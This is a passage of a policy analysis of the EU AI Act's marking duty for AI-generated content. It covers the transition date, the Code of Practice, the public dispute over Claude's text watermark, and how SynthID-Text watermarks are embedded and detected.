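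*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a table the negotiators used to compare their texts, shows the Commission's proposal, the Council's and Parliament's mandates, and the draft agreement. In the version from the evening of 8 May, the date for marking is 2 February 2027 in the Commission and Council texts, 2 November 2026 in Parliament's, and 2 December 2026 in the draft agreement. The agreed date is one month later than in Parliament's mandate and two months earlier than in the Council's.

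The table includes no reason for the choice. Recital 38 of the final law explains why providers should have a reasonable period to adapt, but that explanation would apply equally to three months or six. Matheson describes the outcome only as a compromise on a shorter extension.

A possible explanation lies in another row of the table, which gives the start date of the ban on nudifiers and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Spain had proposed a new ban within the Council, and the subject became a priority for both institutions after a scandal earlier in 2026 over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Council's mandate had the ban starting on 2 February 2027, the same day as its deadline for marking. In the agreed text, both dates moved to 2 December 2026. The negotiators may have treated the two as a pair, which would have been practical, since many providers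 of image generators had to prepare for both. If so, the wish for an earlier ban may have influenced the marking date. But the negotiators could equally have picked a day between their two positions and then used it for both.

Parliament's mandate may also explain why the Council announced a three-month period when the real one lasts four. Parliament had asked for three months, and the Council's press office could have kept that figure from an earlier stage of the talks when it added the new date.

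### Guidance and harm

The choice between November, December and February mattered less than two disagreements behind it. One was whether providers could comply before the guidance was finished. Austria thought they could. Industry thought they needed more time, as did Germany for business products. Both sides had a point. The Act had been in force since August 2024, and nothing prevented providers from adding signed metadata or a watermark before the Code was final, but they could not know whether an authority would later accept the result. Austria considered lenient enforcement a sufficient answer to that uncertainty, while companies wanted the uncertainty resolved before the duty began.

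The other disagreement was about the harm unmarked content would do during the delay. Poland expected such content to weaken moderation, fact-checking and supervision at a politically sensitive time. The Commission expected the delay to save companies money and did not examine the effect of a few more months of unmarked content. Neither quantified its claim. The harm also depends on factors the choice of date could not change, especially whether marks survive ordinary use and whether platforms and newsrooms look for them.

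Belgium's position shows that whether providers needed more time is a separate question from how much harm a delay would do. Belgium accepted that providers would struggle without guidelines but rejected the delay because it feared the harm more. Someone who doubts that marks work could just as consistently agree with Austria that providers had had enough time, yet accept a delay until February because they saw little danger in it.

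## The view that the duty is flawed whatever the date

Some critics consider the date secondary because they think the duty itself is badly designed. In July 2024, shortly before the AI Act entered into force, Lisinska and Castro (2024) argued in *The AI Act’s AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* that watermarking might be neither feasible nor effective for some types of media.

### A duty at odds with the technology

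Schmitt and colleagues gave the most detailed version of the objection in March 2026. They argue that providers would have to design whole systems around transparency from the start, rather than attach a label at the end of an existing process, because the obstacles lie in how generative AI works and in what people do with its output.

The argument begins with the four requirements that the Act leaves undefined. The Act refers providers to technical standards for the details, but the existing ones cover related subjects, such as how an organisation manages its AI. None specifies how to embed or check a mark in a particular kind of output. The feasibility clause is also unclear because the Act does not say who decides what is feasible or at what point in a system's life.

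Schmitt and colleagues then apply the duty to two uses of AI. One is producing synthetic data, which developers use to train models when real data is scarce, expensive or biased. If the synthetic images carry a watermark, a model trained on them may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the content. Suppose a developer wants a model to spot diseased crops, and only the pictures of disease are synthetic. The watermark appears in every picture of disease and no others, so the model can score perfectly in training by detecting the watermark, and will fail on real photographs.

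Yet the marks are also fragile, and developers often damage them by accident when they compress, resize and crop images to prepare a dataset. The law still requires the marks to last, even though developers need clean data. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that providers offer two versions of each dataset, one with machine-readable marks that developers can remove before training and one with a watermark that people can recognise. Maintaining both would cost more, and it is unclear whether the law allows anyone to remove the marks.

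The other use is automated fact-checking, in which a system picks out a claim, retrieves evidence, judges whether the claim is true and writes a justification. Schmitt and colleagues argue that the exemption for standard editing does not apply, because the system is judging a claim instead of polishing someone's text. The provider must therefore mark the justification. But a journalist will usually revise it before publication, and the watermark is unlikely to survive. Two versions would not help here, because the journalist edits the text between generation and publication.

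Metadata does not solve the problem either. A system may base a verdict on several sources and weight them differently, and common metadata formats such as Dublin Core and Schema.org cannot record this.

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that there are three gaps in the law and the standards around it:

- There is no marking format that works across platforms for content in which human and AI contributions are mixed.
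- The requirement of reliability does not fit models that can give different answers to the same question.
- There is no guidance on adapting disclosures to people with different levels of expertise.

### How much depends on a second mark

The Commission did not adopt Schmitt and colleagues' view that Article 50(2) also requires a human-readable mark. The wording of Article 50(2) does not support it either, and their own summary of the paragraph mentions only machine-readable marking.

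Part of the argument fails without the second mark. A provider of synthetic data does not need a version with a visible watermark, so the supposed conflict between the two kinds of mark does not arise. Most of the gap concerning expertise also disappears, because it rests largely on how well a fact-checking system explains its verdicts to journalists, which Article 50(2) does not regulate. The provider only has to make sure that people can understand the detector's result.

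The wording of Article 50(2) weakens the point about reliability, because "reliable" there describes the marking solution, not the model's answers. The Commission defines it as accurate detection. Varied answers can still carry a mark that a detector finds, and text watermarks depend on that variation because they use the model's freedom to choose between words. The lack of a stated accuracy threshold is still a problem. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, also found it hard to turn the four standards into measurable tests, a problem that exists whether or not people must be able to read the mark.

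The risk to training data remains, but it is smaller. A model can learn an invisible watermark as easily as a visible one, but signed metadata doesn't change the pixels, so a provider could avoid the problem wherever metadata is enough. The Commission's exclusion for strictly technical material inside a company may also cover some datasets.

The fact-checking example is the strongest. A journalist's revision destroys a machine-readable mark whether or not the text also had a visible one, so the mark will often be missing from the text that people finally read. This does not show that the provider has broken the law, since marks must be robust only as far as is technically feasible. A later deadline would not have prevented the loss, though it could have helped with the missing standards and formats.

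### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026 the criticism moved from academic papers to a wider public. On 10 August Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, updated a help page to say that new Claude models would watermark the text they generated worldwide and that users could not switch this off, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*. The page did not explain the method, but Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) did so four days later.

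When a language model writes, it often has several suitable next words and picks one at random. Anthropic's system replaces the random number with a value computed from a secret key and the preceding words. Anyone with the key can later check whether the words fit the pattern. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game using the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is the same for the players, but someone who knows pi can later recognise where the moves came from. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since then.

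Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements within a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, although no one had published evidence that it worked. In mid-August, as Search Engine Journal noted, Anthropic's help page did not yet list any model that carried the mark, so the early critics were mostly judging an announcement.

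In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) reduce the users' objections to four claims. They took these from press coverage and widely read online discussions, and did not measure how many people held each one.

| Users' claim | Anthropic's assurance |
|---|---|
| The watermark makes the text worse. | It has no practical effect on quality or content, and readers cannot perceive it. |
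| It secretly identifies the user. | It contains no identifying information, and no one can trace it to a person, organisation or chat. |
| It is easy to remove and therefore useless. | It will probably survive light editing. |
| It is impossible to remove and therefore inescapable. | A complete rewrite removes it. |

The company also promised that the watermark adds no hidden characters and no extra tokens, the units of text by which it charges customers.

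#### Quality

John Gruber's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), published on Daring Fireball, made the most forceful argument that watermarking lowers the quality of text. Gruber wrote that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that he wants a tool to choose the best word every time. If a secret key makes a chatbot name bananas instead of pineapple as a favourite fruit, the text has changed for a reason that does not serve the reader. He concluded that watermarking must, by definition, make text worse. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* likewise accused AI companies of treating words as interchangeable.

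Gruber's conclusion follows for some watermarks, but not for the kind Anthropic describes. Some methods raise the scores of favoured words, so the model uses them more often. His account of "green" and "red" word lists fits those methods. If Anthropic's system changes only the source of the randomness, bananas are as likely as before, and an unwatermarked model would also have left the choice of fruit to chance. Even then, as Nemecek and colleagues note, a single fixed key makes repeated answers to the same question more alike, though developers can reduce this effect. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that alters the probabilities. Anthropic's description implies that it does not use that setting, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

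Anthropic cited Google's finding that Gemini users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. Daring Fireball objected that nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down for choosing the wrong fruit. The objection is fair, since the ratings could miss small losses in quality, but it is not evidence that such losses occur.

Two people who led work on the Code of Practice also rejected the claim about quality, according to a summary of their comments to the news site Euractiv in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, chaired the Code's first working group, and Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, was a vice-chair (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Bontcheva said that quality suffers only in very short texts, so the drafters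 agreed on a threshold of 200 tokens after discussing it with major providers. Pedreschi agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also denied that the rules make AI writing worse.

Bontcheva concedes slightly more than Anthropic did, since she accepts that watermarking can harm a short text. This is possibly because a detector has fewer words to examine in a short text, so a provider would have to interfere more with each word choice to make the mark detectable. All three speakers were defending rules they had helped to write or that their institution oversees. Their replies, as Uuk reports them, address quality but not hidden identification or who can check the companies' statements.

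#### Identification and removal

Suspicion of hidden identification had some history. In 2025 users found invisible characters in text from ChatGPT, and its developer, OpenAI, said they were a by-product of training. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's announcement the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of a "right to private thoughts free of a digital trail". The published version of SynthID-Text stores nothing about the user. Other text watermarks can carry a short message such as an account number, so Anthropic's assurance describes the company's decision rather than a limit of the technology.

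Critics argued that the watermark was useless because it was easy to remove, and that it enabled surveillance because it was inescapable. These claims contradict each other, yet Nemecek and colleagues found both in the same discussions. The second also appeared in commercial advice. For example, *The Stamp of Shame*, published by the editing firm Lex Academic, called the watermark "irremovable but invisible". Research contradicts both claims, because the mark tends to survive light edits but not a thorough paraphrase.

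The software developer James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, makes a more careful and consistent version of the complaint. He argues that the mark stays in the text of people who use AI harmlessly, while anyone who wants to deceive can remove it by rewriting. The burden then falls mainly on honest users. Defenders of marking can answer that it still identifies text nobody has tried to disguise. The developer Donn Felker pointed out that it can also help developers keep AI output out of their training data. Schmitt and colleagues feared that watermarks would spoil synthetic data, but that concern does not apply to developers who want only human writing.

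#### What a mark says about the writer

Many users feared that others would misjudge their work. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic itself warned that a detector might find the mark even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated a person's writing. The company qualified this on 14 August, saying that a proofread text may contain too few of Claude's choices for a detector to find the mark, because almost all the words are the author's. A translation does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

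The Commission's Guidelines exempt both spellchecking and translation, so Anthropic marks more than the law requires. It also marks text outside the EU, saying it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region. Gruber dislikes the EU's rules but blames Anthropic for imposing them on the rest of the world. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, thinks it reasonable for a system of this size not to separate text Claude wrote from text it contributed to. This part of the dispute concerns how one company complies and gives little reason to reject Article 50(2).

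In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp and three colleagues (2026) argue that even perfect detection would reveal little about a person's intellectual contribution. A researcher might spend years on an idea and let Claude phrase the result, while another might type out someone else's idea by hand. Only the first text would carry a mark. Article 50(2) concerns the origin of content, not who deserves credit for it, so this argument is a warning to universities and publishers about how they use detectors.

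False accusations are a further risk, which OpenAI raised in 2024 when explaining why it had built a text watermark but not released it. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would flag 10,000 in a million human-written essays. OpenAI also feared that detection would harm non-native speakers most, because they rely more on AI for help with writing. There is evidence that detectors that judge style flag these writers too often, but Nemecek and colleagues caution that this evidence does not apply directly to watermark detectors, which look for a key.

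### What outsiders can check

The investor Bill Gurley complained that if only Anthropic could read the mark, the company would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor". Nemecek and colleagues build a general argument on this problem. They think the failure is that outsiders cannot verify either the users' claims or the company's assurances, but they do not object to watermarking itself.

They argue that much of the confusion comes from mixing up a published method with a product. Researchers can download SynthID-Text and test it on publicly available models. Their own tests found little or no loss of quality. But Claude may use different settings, and Anthropic has not disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark, how it manages its keys or whether it switches the watermark off where the model has little choice of words. A company has a motive to switch it off in computer code, where a watermark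 can introduce errors and is hard to detect.

Nemecek and colleagues therefore sort the disputed statements by what it would take to settle them. Some fall into more than one category because the public can test the method but not the product.

Anthropic said that its watermark adds no hidden characters and no extra tokens. Anyone can test these claims by inspecting Claude's text character by character and comparing the number of tokens the company reports. Such checks have so far supported them.

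To find out whether the watermark makes Claude's writing worse, researchers would have to compare answers from the same model with the watermark on and off. Only Anthropic can supply these pairs, because users cannot turn the watermark off. Nemecek and colleagues say that producing them only requires changing a setting, and conclude that the company is choosing to withhold the evidence.

Anthropic says no one can trace the watermark to a customer. But if it secretly gave each customer a different key, it could find the source of a text by trying the keys until one matched. The text would contain no name or number, and outsiders could not tell by experiment whether customers had separate keys or shared one. To verify the claim, an independent auditor would have to inspect how the company assigns its keys, and no body yet has the accreditation and access to do so.

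They propose five remedies. Companies could carry out two on their own: releasing paired outputs together with a detector that reports a score, and disclosing their settings. The other three are accredited audits, a common test protocol and a shared interface for querying every provider's detector. Without a common protocol, a watermark could pass one benchmark and fail another. The audits would come with a way to dispute a detector's result without going through the company that issued it. Article 50 requires none of this, although it allows the Commission to set binding common rules if the Code proves inadequate.

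The argument is persuasive about what outsiders can know, but less so about why people were angry. Nemecek and colleagues attribute the reaction in August to the lack of verification. Yet Google had used the same method in Gemini for two years, also without outside checks, and attracted far less attention. Better evidence would not have satisfied every critic either. Gruber objects to any influence on word choice that does not serve the user, and he would not accept a loss of quality even if it were too small to measure.

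Some of the missing access has since become available. By November, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other groups could apply to use Anthropic's watermark detector, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. With the detector, they can test how well the mark in Claude's text survives editing and how often the detector is wrong, but not whether the watermark affects quality. In October, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published detection rates for its own text watermark at a stated false-alarm target. In September, Nemecek and colleagues had found no provider that disclosed such calibration.

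The general public still had little access to detection tools. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, quotes Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal Anthropic credits as an origin of its watermarking method. On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, Aaronson was "gratified" that the EU had passed the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

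## What the Code of Practice requires and whether it came in time

The Code of Practice allows providers to keep their text detectors from the general public, so the shortage Aaronson regretted does not by itself show that companies broke their commitments. The Code describes how a provider can meet Article 50(2). Businesses had cited its delay as a reason to postpone the marking duty. The final version dates from 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

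Six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Pedreschi, wrote the Code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the systems built on them, appointed them and organised the consultations. The experts published two drafts before the final text. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) set out the main commitments in December, and *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) revised them the following March.

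The final Code has one section for providers and another for deployers. The provider section has four commitments, covering marking, detection, the four standards in the Act, and testing. Signatories must carry out measures that use the word "will", while those that use "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

### Two layers of marking

Signatories must generally attach signed metadata to their systems' output and put an imperceptible watermark in it. The European Commission's published text applies this rule to audio, images, video and "containerised text", meaning text in a structured file such as a PDF or Word document. The drafters required both layers because no single technique yet met all four of the Act's standards, particularly for content that people can share online.

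The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content and carry a digital signature. It must also include a timestamp if the time is available to the system. Naming the AI system and its provider is optional. The Code does not specify a standard, but the IPTC notes that only C2PA's technology meets these criteria, so providers had little to decide about the metadata.

Metadata can also reveal information about the person who made the content. In April 2026 the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) criticised the second draft for addressing privacy in its measures on watermarks and fingerprints but not in its measure on signed metadata. WITNESS expected companies to disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, and did not think the EU's general data protection law was enough. Under the final version, signatories that add extra metadata should leave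 out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks for it.

A single layer is enough for some generators built into physical products, if the product is a closed environment that mainly gives instructions and has technical safeguards to keep the output inside it. The car navigation system that the Commission describes in its Guidelines would probably qualify. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. If the chatbot exports the same answer as a PDF, the file needs signed metadata as well.

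Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The drafters chose this threshold because they believed current methods could mark texts of that length with at least basic reliability, and they expected it to fall as methods improve. Shorter free-form text may carry no marking, and this includes many social media posts and product reviews, which are easy to generate in large numbers. The Act itself sets no minimum length, so the exemption depends on what is technically feasible, and providers could not rely on it once a reliable method for shorter texts became common.

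Signatories may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, but these are not enough on their own. They may replace the two layers with a different method, even a single one, if they can prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well. The second draft required independently verified benchmarks as proof. The final version allows documented internal tests, which the authorities can review, until recognised benchmarks exist.

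Under another measure, when a user uploads a picture for editing, the signatory's system must keep the existing metadata as far as is technically feasible. This duty covers only metadata, so an image editor that redraws a picture may destroy another company's watermark without breaching the duty. Signatories must also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks and may not market tools for defeating marks.

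### Access to detectors

Signatories must provide a way to detect each type of mark they use. They can publish a specification that others can use to build detection software, offer a program to download, or run an online service. If the public may come across a system's output, the signatory must give the public access to the detector. A company whose generator serves only a client's staff may limit access to those staff if safeguards prevent the content from spreading further.

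The rule is looser for watermarks in free-form text. Detection is less reliable there and a wrong result could mislead people, so signatories may limit access to the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations. Signatories must lift the restriction once more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date or accuracy level for this. Until then, a reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote an article may have to ask one of these experts to check it. This departs from the general principle in the Guidelines that people who come across AI-generated content should have access to a detector.

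Detection must be free, with one exception. If a system has fewer than a million monthly users and its detector is expensive to run, the provider may charge a reasonable fee to someone who submits an unusually large number of requests. The user threshold applies to the system rather than the company, so a large company with a little-used generator could also charge. Authorities, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations always have free and unlimited access.

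The detector must indicate whether it found metadata, a watermark or some other evidence. Users can request a digitally signed copy of the result, which a journalist could keep as proof of a check. The provider must delete the submitted content straight afterwards. In both drafts, Bontcheva and colleagues also wanted detectors to indicate how certain each result was. The final version does not require this, so a detector could report a faint watermark and a strong one in the same way.

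Under the final Code, an online detector only has to be accessible to users in the EU. The second draft included a requirement to host detectors in the EU or let people run them locally, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the final Code with the drafts, still lists.

### Tests without pass marks

Signatories must test their marks and detectors under realistic conditions, both before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards. To test reliability, they measure how often the detector is wrong on unaltered content of different lengths, sizes and subjects. The samples must include material from other sources, because otherwise a detector that flagged everything would appear to make no errors.

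Signatories then repeat the measurements after common alterations. For images, these include cropping, recompression, screenshots, and printing and scanning; for text, they include replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, such as copying a mark onto genuine content. They need to show that their techniques meet the standards in combination, so the watermark can make up for a weakness in the metadata.

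The Code sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "low error rates" and a "high level of reliability", as far as is technically feasible. It has no numerical measure of effectiveness, only an assessment of whether people can use the detector and understand the results. Providers that waited for the final Code learned which tests to run, but the complaint that a company cannot tell whether its watermark is good enough still applies, because the Code doesn't specify a passing score.

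Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, signatories use their own and can choose whether to involve outside experts, so two companies could choose tests of different difficulty and both report good results. The Code requires signatories to "test and report" on performance but doesn't specify who should receive the report. If the authorities make a reasoned request, signatories must give them a description of their compliance process. WITNESS asked for stronger public reporting requirements after the second draft, but the final version does not require signatories to publish their test results.

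### Interoperable detection by 2 February 2027

Signatories must use the existing common standard for signed metadata from the start. Watermarks had no such standard in June 2026, so the Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to spare people from trying one provider's detector after another. They must adopt at least one of these solutions:

- a common interface through which a single tool can query different providers' detectors and interpret the answers
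- a "signpost", meaning a publicly readable mark in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories that any other signatory may join
- another solution that works comparably well.

The second draft would have required something like the signpost for audio, images and video. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledged that a mark anyone can read is not guaranteed to be secure. If someone removes it, a fact-checker has to go back to trying every detector. The drawback of the choice in the final version is that companies may adopt different solutions. The Code requires a shared detector to work with others but does not guarantee one tool will be enough for every picture.

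In effect, signatories received a further transition period for interoperability, one of the Act's four standards. A provider of an older system had to start marking by 2 December 2026 but had two more months, until February 2027, to make its watermark detection work with other companies' tools. A provider that launched a new system on 2 August had six months. The drafters could defend this because the Act requires interoperability only as far as it is technically feasible. A company that has not signed cannot rely on the February date, though it can make the same argument about feasibility.

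The Commission had originally proposed the same date for older systems to begin marking. The Code gives no reason for choosing it, and no published account appears to link it to that proposal. Freshfields, for example, lists the date after 2 August and 2 December without mentioning the proposal. The drafters may have taken the date from the proposal or simply counted six months from 2 August. The match may be a coincidence, since the negotiators had abandoned February as the marking deadline by June.

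### Open-weight models and smaller firms

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the models. If separate software adds the watermark, a user can switch that software off. In the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues wanted developers to build the mark into the weights during training. They acknowledged that this would offer limited security, because the watermark's secret key would have to be distributed with the model in some form.

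The second draft dropped the idea. The final Code only encourages model developers to build in watermarking, although WITNESS had said the rules for open-weight models needed strengthening. Signatories must prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but providers of free and open-source systems need only advise against it in their documentation. Signatories do not have to keep a signing key secret where the system runs on a user's own computer and secrecy is impossible.

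A company that builds a product on an open-weight model is the provider of that product and must mark its output. But the Code does not ensure that an image made at home with the bare model carries a mark.

Small firms get lighter requirements mainly for paperwork and staff training, which can be proportionate to their size. They still need both layers of marking and a detector. Their easiest option is to use a model whose supplier already marks the output and provides detection, and they may also rely on the supplier's test results. The second draft would have allowed this only with suppliers that had joined the Code and shown the authorities that they complied. The final version removed that condition, which gives small firms more suppliers to choose from.

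### What a signature is worth

The Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 50 bind companies whether or not they sign it, as the law firm Morais Leitão points out. Signing does not guarantee compliance. Under some EU product laws, a company that follows an official technical standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities must treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. According to recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes of practice grant no such presumption, and the Code itself says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

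Signing the Code does make compliance easier to demonstrate, because the EU has formally assessed it as adequate. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*, the Commission issued its opinion on 8 July 2026 and the AI Board, which represents the member states, completed its assessment on 9 July. Companies could sign earlier, but their signatures depended on a positive assessment. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that without the assessment, adherence would have carried less weight with the authorities.

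Before the Omnibus revised Article 50(7), the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a type of binding decision, which gave the code general validity across the EU. The European Parliament and the Council removed that power because they considered approval unnecessary for a document with limited legal effect. The Commission now assesses whether following a code is adequate to ensure compliance, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. If it finds the code inadequate, it may still adopt binding common rules.

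The new version entered into force on 27 July, after both assessments. The European Commission also gave its opinion a day before the Board, although the new version prescribes the opposite order. This probably makes no difference to signatories, because the Commission regards the old and new procedures as having the same legal effect.

The Code is voluntary, but it may also affect companies that don't sign it. Authorities will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, while non-signatories must show by other adequate means that they meet Article 50. A non-signatory that marks images only with a watermark, for example, must explain how that single layer satisfies all four standards. The Commission warns that non-signatories may have to carry out a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. It adds that different national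 authorities will assess these companies individually, so a company could have to defend the same method more than once.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and about half of them were small and recent companies. By 18 November the total was 266. Of these, 219 had signed the section for deployers and 103 the section for providers, so 56 had signed both. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some of the 103 may have no marking duty, because developers of models and suppliers of detection tools can also sign that section. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many generators the commitments cover. Companies must accept a whole section rather than choose among its commitments, but they can withdraw at any time.

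### Whether the Code came in time

Whether providers had enough notice depends on which document one counts from.

| Document | Date | Time before 2 August 2026 | Time before 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the Code | December 2025 | Over 7 months | Over 11 months |
| Second draft of the Code | March 2026 | Over 4 months | Over 8 months |
| Final Code | 10 June 2026 | 53 days | 175 days |
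| Commission's opinion on adequacy | 8 July 2026 | 25 days | 147 days |
| Final Guidelines | 20 July 2026 | 13 days | 135 days |

The complaint is strongest for new systems. A company that planned to launch a generator on 2 August had less than eight weeks after the final Code was published to add any missing layer, set up a detector and test both. It had the Commission's final interpretation of the law for less than two of those weeks. The transition period more than tripled the time companies had with the final Code for older systems, but it did not apply to new ones.

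Providers did not have to start from nothing in June, however. The drafts had already told them much of what the Code would contain.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata and watermark | Both required | Both required | Both required, with two exceptions |
| Free-form text | Watermark and signed certificate | Watermark, with certificate encouraged | Watermark only |
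| Very short text | Left open | Exempt from watermarking, no length given | Exempt from watermarking below 200 tokens |
| Marks built into open-weight models | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Forensic detection without marks | Required of model developers | Optional | Optional |
| Interoperable watermark detection | Shared detector or information in the content, no date | Extra public watermark, no date | One of several solutions by 2 February 2027 |

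The drafts of the Code called for both signed metadata and a watermark from December 2025. An image-generator provider that began work on both then would not have had to undo it later. Most later changes removed or softened requirements, so a company that followed the drafts risked building too much rather than too little.

That risk was still a reason to delay some features. A company could have spent months on signed certificates for text or an additional public watermark, only to find that neither was compulsory. Bontcheva and colleagues described the first draft as "high-level and broad" and said they had lacked the time for detailed proposals. In March they were still asking for technical advice on how companies could carry out the marking and detection measures. Before 8 July, no one could be sure that the Commission would find the Code adequate.

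Providers of text generators had more reason to wait than providers of image generators. They learned only in June that a watermark alone would be enough for free-form text, that they could restrict access to the detector, and where the threshold would lie. Companies that sell coding assistants did not even know whether the duty would cover source code. In the first draft, the experts asked how providers might mark software code but left questions about the scope of the law to the Guidelines, which eventually excluded source code. The Commission had published draft Guidelines, open for comment until 3 June, so companies had some indication of its thinking before the final version appeared.

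The techniques already existed, including the C2PA standard and the watermark Google had used on Gemini's text since 2024. The drafters wrote in June that several marking techniques were "readily available". The study of image and video marking for the European Commission (2026) found several techniques promising in robustness and scalability, though none was a complete solution in every context. Companies could therefore start without inventing a method, but they had to adapt one to their products, and a small firm that depended on its model supplier could not finish before the supplier did.

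Interoperable watermark detection is the only measure with its own later date. The drafters may have thought companies could manage everything else on time, but their timetable is weak evidence of how long the work takes because they had no power to move the dates in the Act.

The European Commission responded to the complaint about timing by saying that the Code's publication date does not change the date in the Act. It also cited the planned transition period and said that providers need not mark older content retroactively. This is legally correct, but it does not help a company with a new system. The Commission was also partly responsible for the late publication. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but according to Digital Policy Alert, the AI Office did not invite participants to help draft the Code until 4 September 2025. Drafting then took about nine months. Had it started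 half a year earlier and taken as long, providers would have had the final text before the end of 2025.

On balance, the late guidance justified some extra time, especially for text, for detectors and for firms that depended on suppliers, but it does not explain why a large provider would have needed until December to attach signed metadata to images.

Judging whether four months was enough for older systems requires evidence beyond the calendar. The most useful would be dated records of when providers began the work, when each layer and detector went into operation, and what caused any delay. These would show whether late companies had been waiting for the Code, a supplier or internal budget approval. Independent tests soon after 2 December, with results by content type and company size, would also be needed because a provider could meet the deadline with a mark that fails in ordinary use.

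The best test of whether the transition period was long enough would be the companies that started only when the final Code appeared. It was long enough if most of them had durable marks and a working detector by December, and too short if most had worked steadily and still failed. A count of unmarked systems could not answer the question, because it would also include companies that never tried.

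## Can marked text be detected reliably?

A detector can usually recognise a watermark in a long passage of open-ended prose that nobody has changed much. It misses many watermarks in text that is short, predictable or edited. These misses matter because an answer in a chat window carries no other marking. Most of the public evidence concerns SynthID-Text, the method used to watermark text from Gemini and Claude.

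### How the key steers the choice of words

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only the draw. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the new draw as a knockout tournament:

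1. The software combines the last four tokens with the provider's secret key to compute a number called a seed. The same four tokens and the same key always give the same seed.
2. From the seed, it computes a score of 0 or 1 for each token. The scores behave like coin tosses, so about half the vocabulary gets a 1, but nobody without the key can tell which half.
3. It draws a set of candidates from the model's own probabilities. A likely token may appear in the set several times.
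4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the higher score wins, and chance settles ties.
5. The winners meet in further rounds, each with new scores, until one token remains. That token goes into the text.

Three rounds need eight candidates. Google's researchers generally used thirty rounds, which would need over a billion candidates, so a faster calculation replaces the individual draws.

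Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and", an example from Anthropic, and "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to come next. The key may favour "grey" here and "overcast" after a different phrase. A word the model would never have used cannot win, because it never becomes a candidate. If every match has two competitors, then averaged over all possible seeds, each word wins as often as the model would have chosen it without the watermark. The method's stronger setting puts more competitors into each match, which changes the probabilities and lowers quality somewhat.

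When a phrase recurs within an answer, SynthID-Text marks only the first occurrence, because the same seed would push the text in the same direction again and could cause loops. Repetitive text therefore carries a little less signal.

### How the detector scores a text

The detector uses the key to recompute the seed at each position, looks up the scores of the token that actually follows, and averages them. For a text of T tokens and a tournament of m rounds, the result is:

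Score = (sum of all the 0s and 1s) ÷ (m × T)

Unwatermarked text averages about 0.5, because its author chose the words without regard to the key. Watermarked text averages higher, because tokens with a score of 1 tended to win their matches. The detector reports a watermark if the average exceeds a threshold.

A lower threshold catches more marked texts but also flags more unmarked ones. This tradeoff is less severe for longer passages because random high and low scores average out, so a smaller excess above 0.5 is convincing evidence of a watermark.

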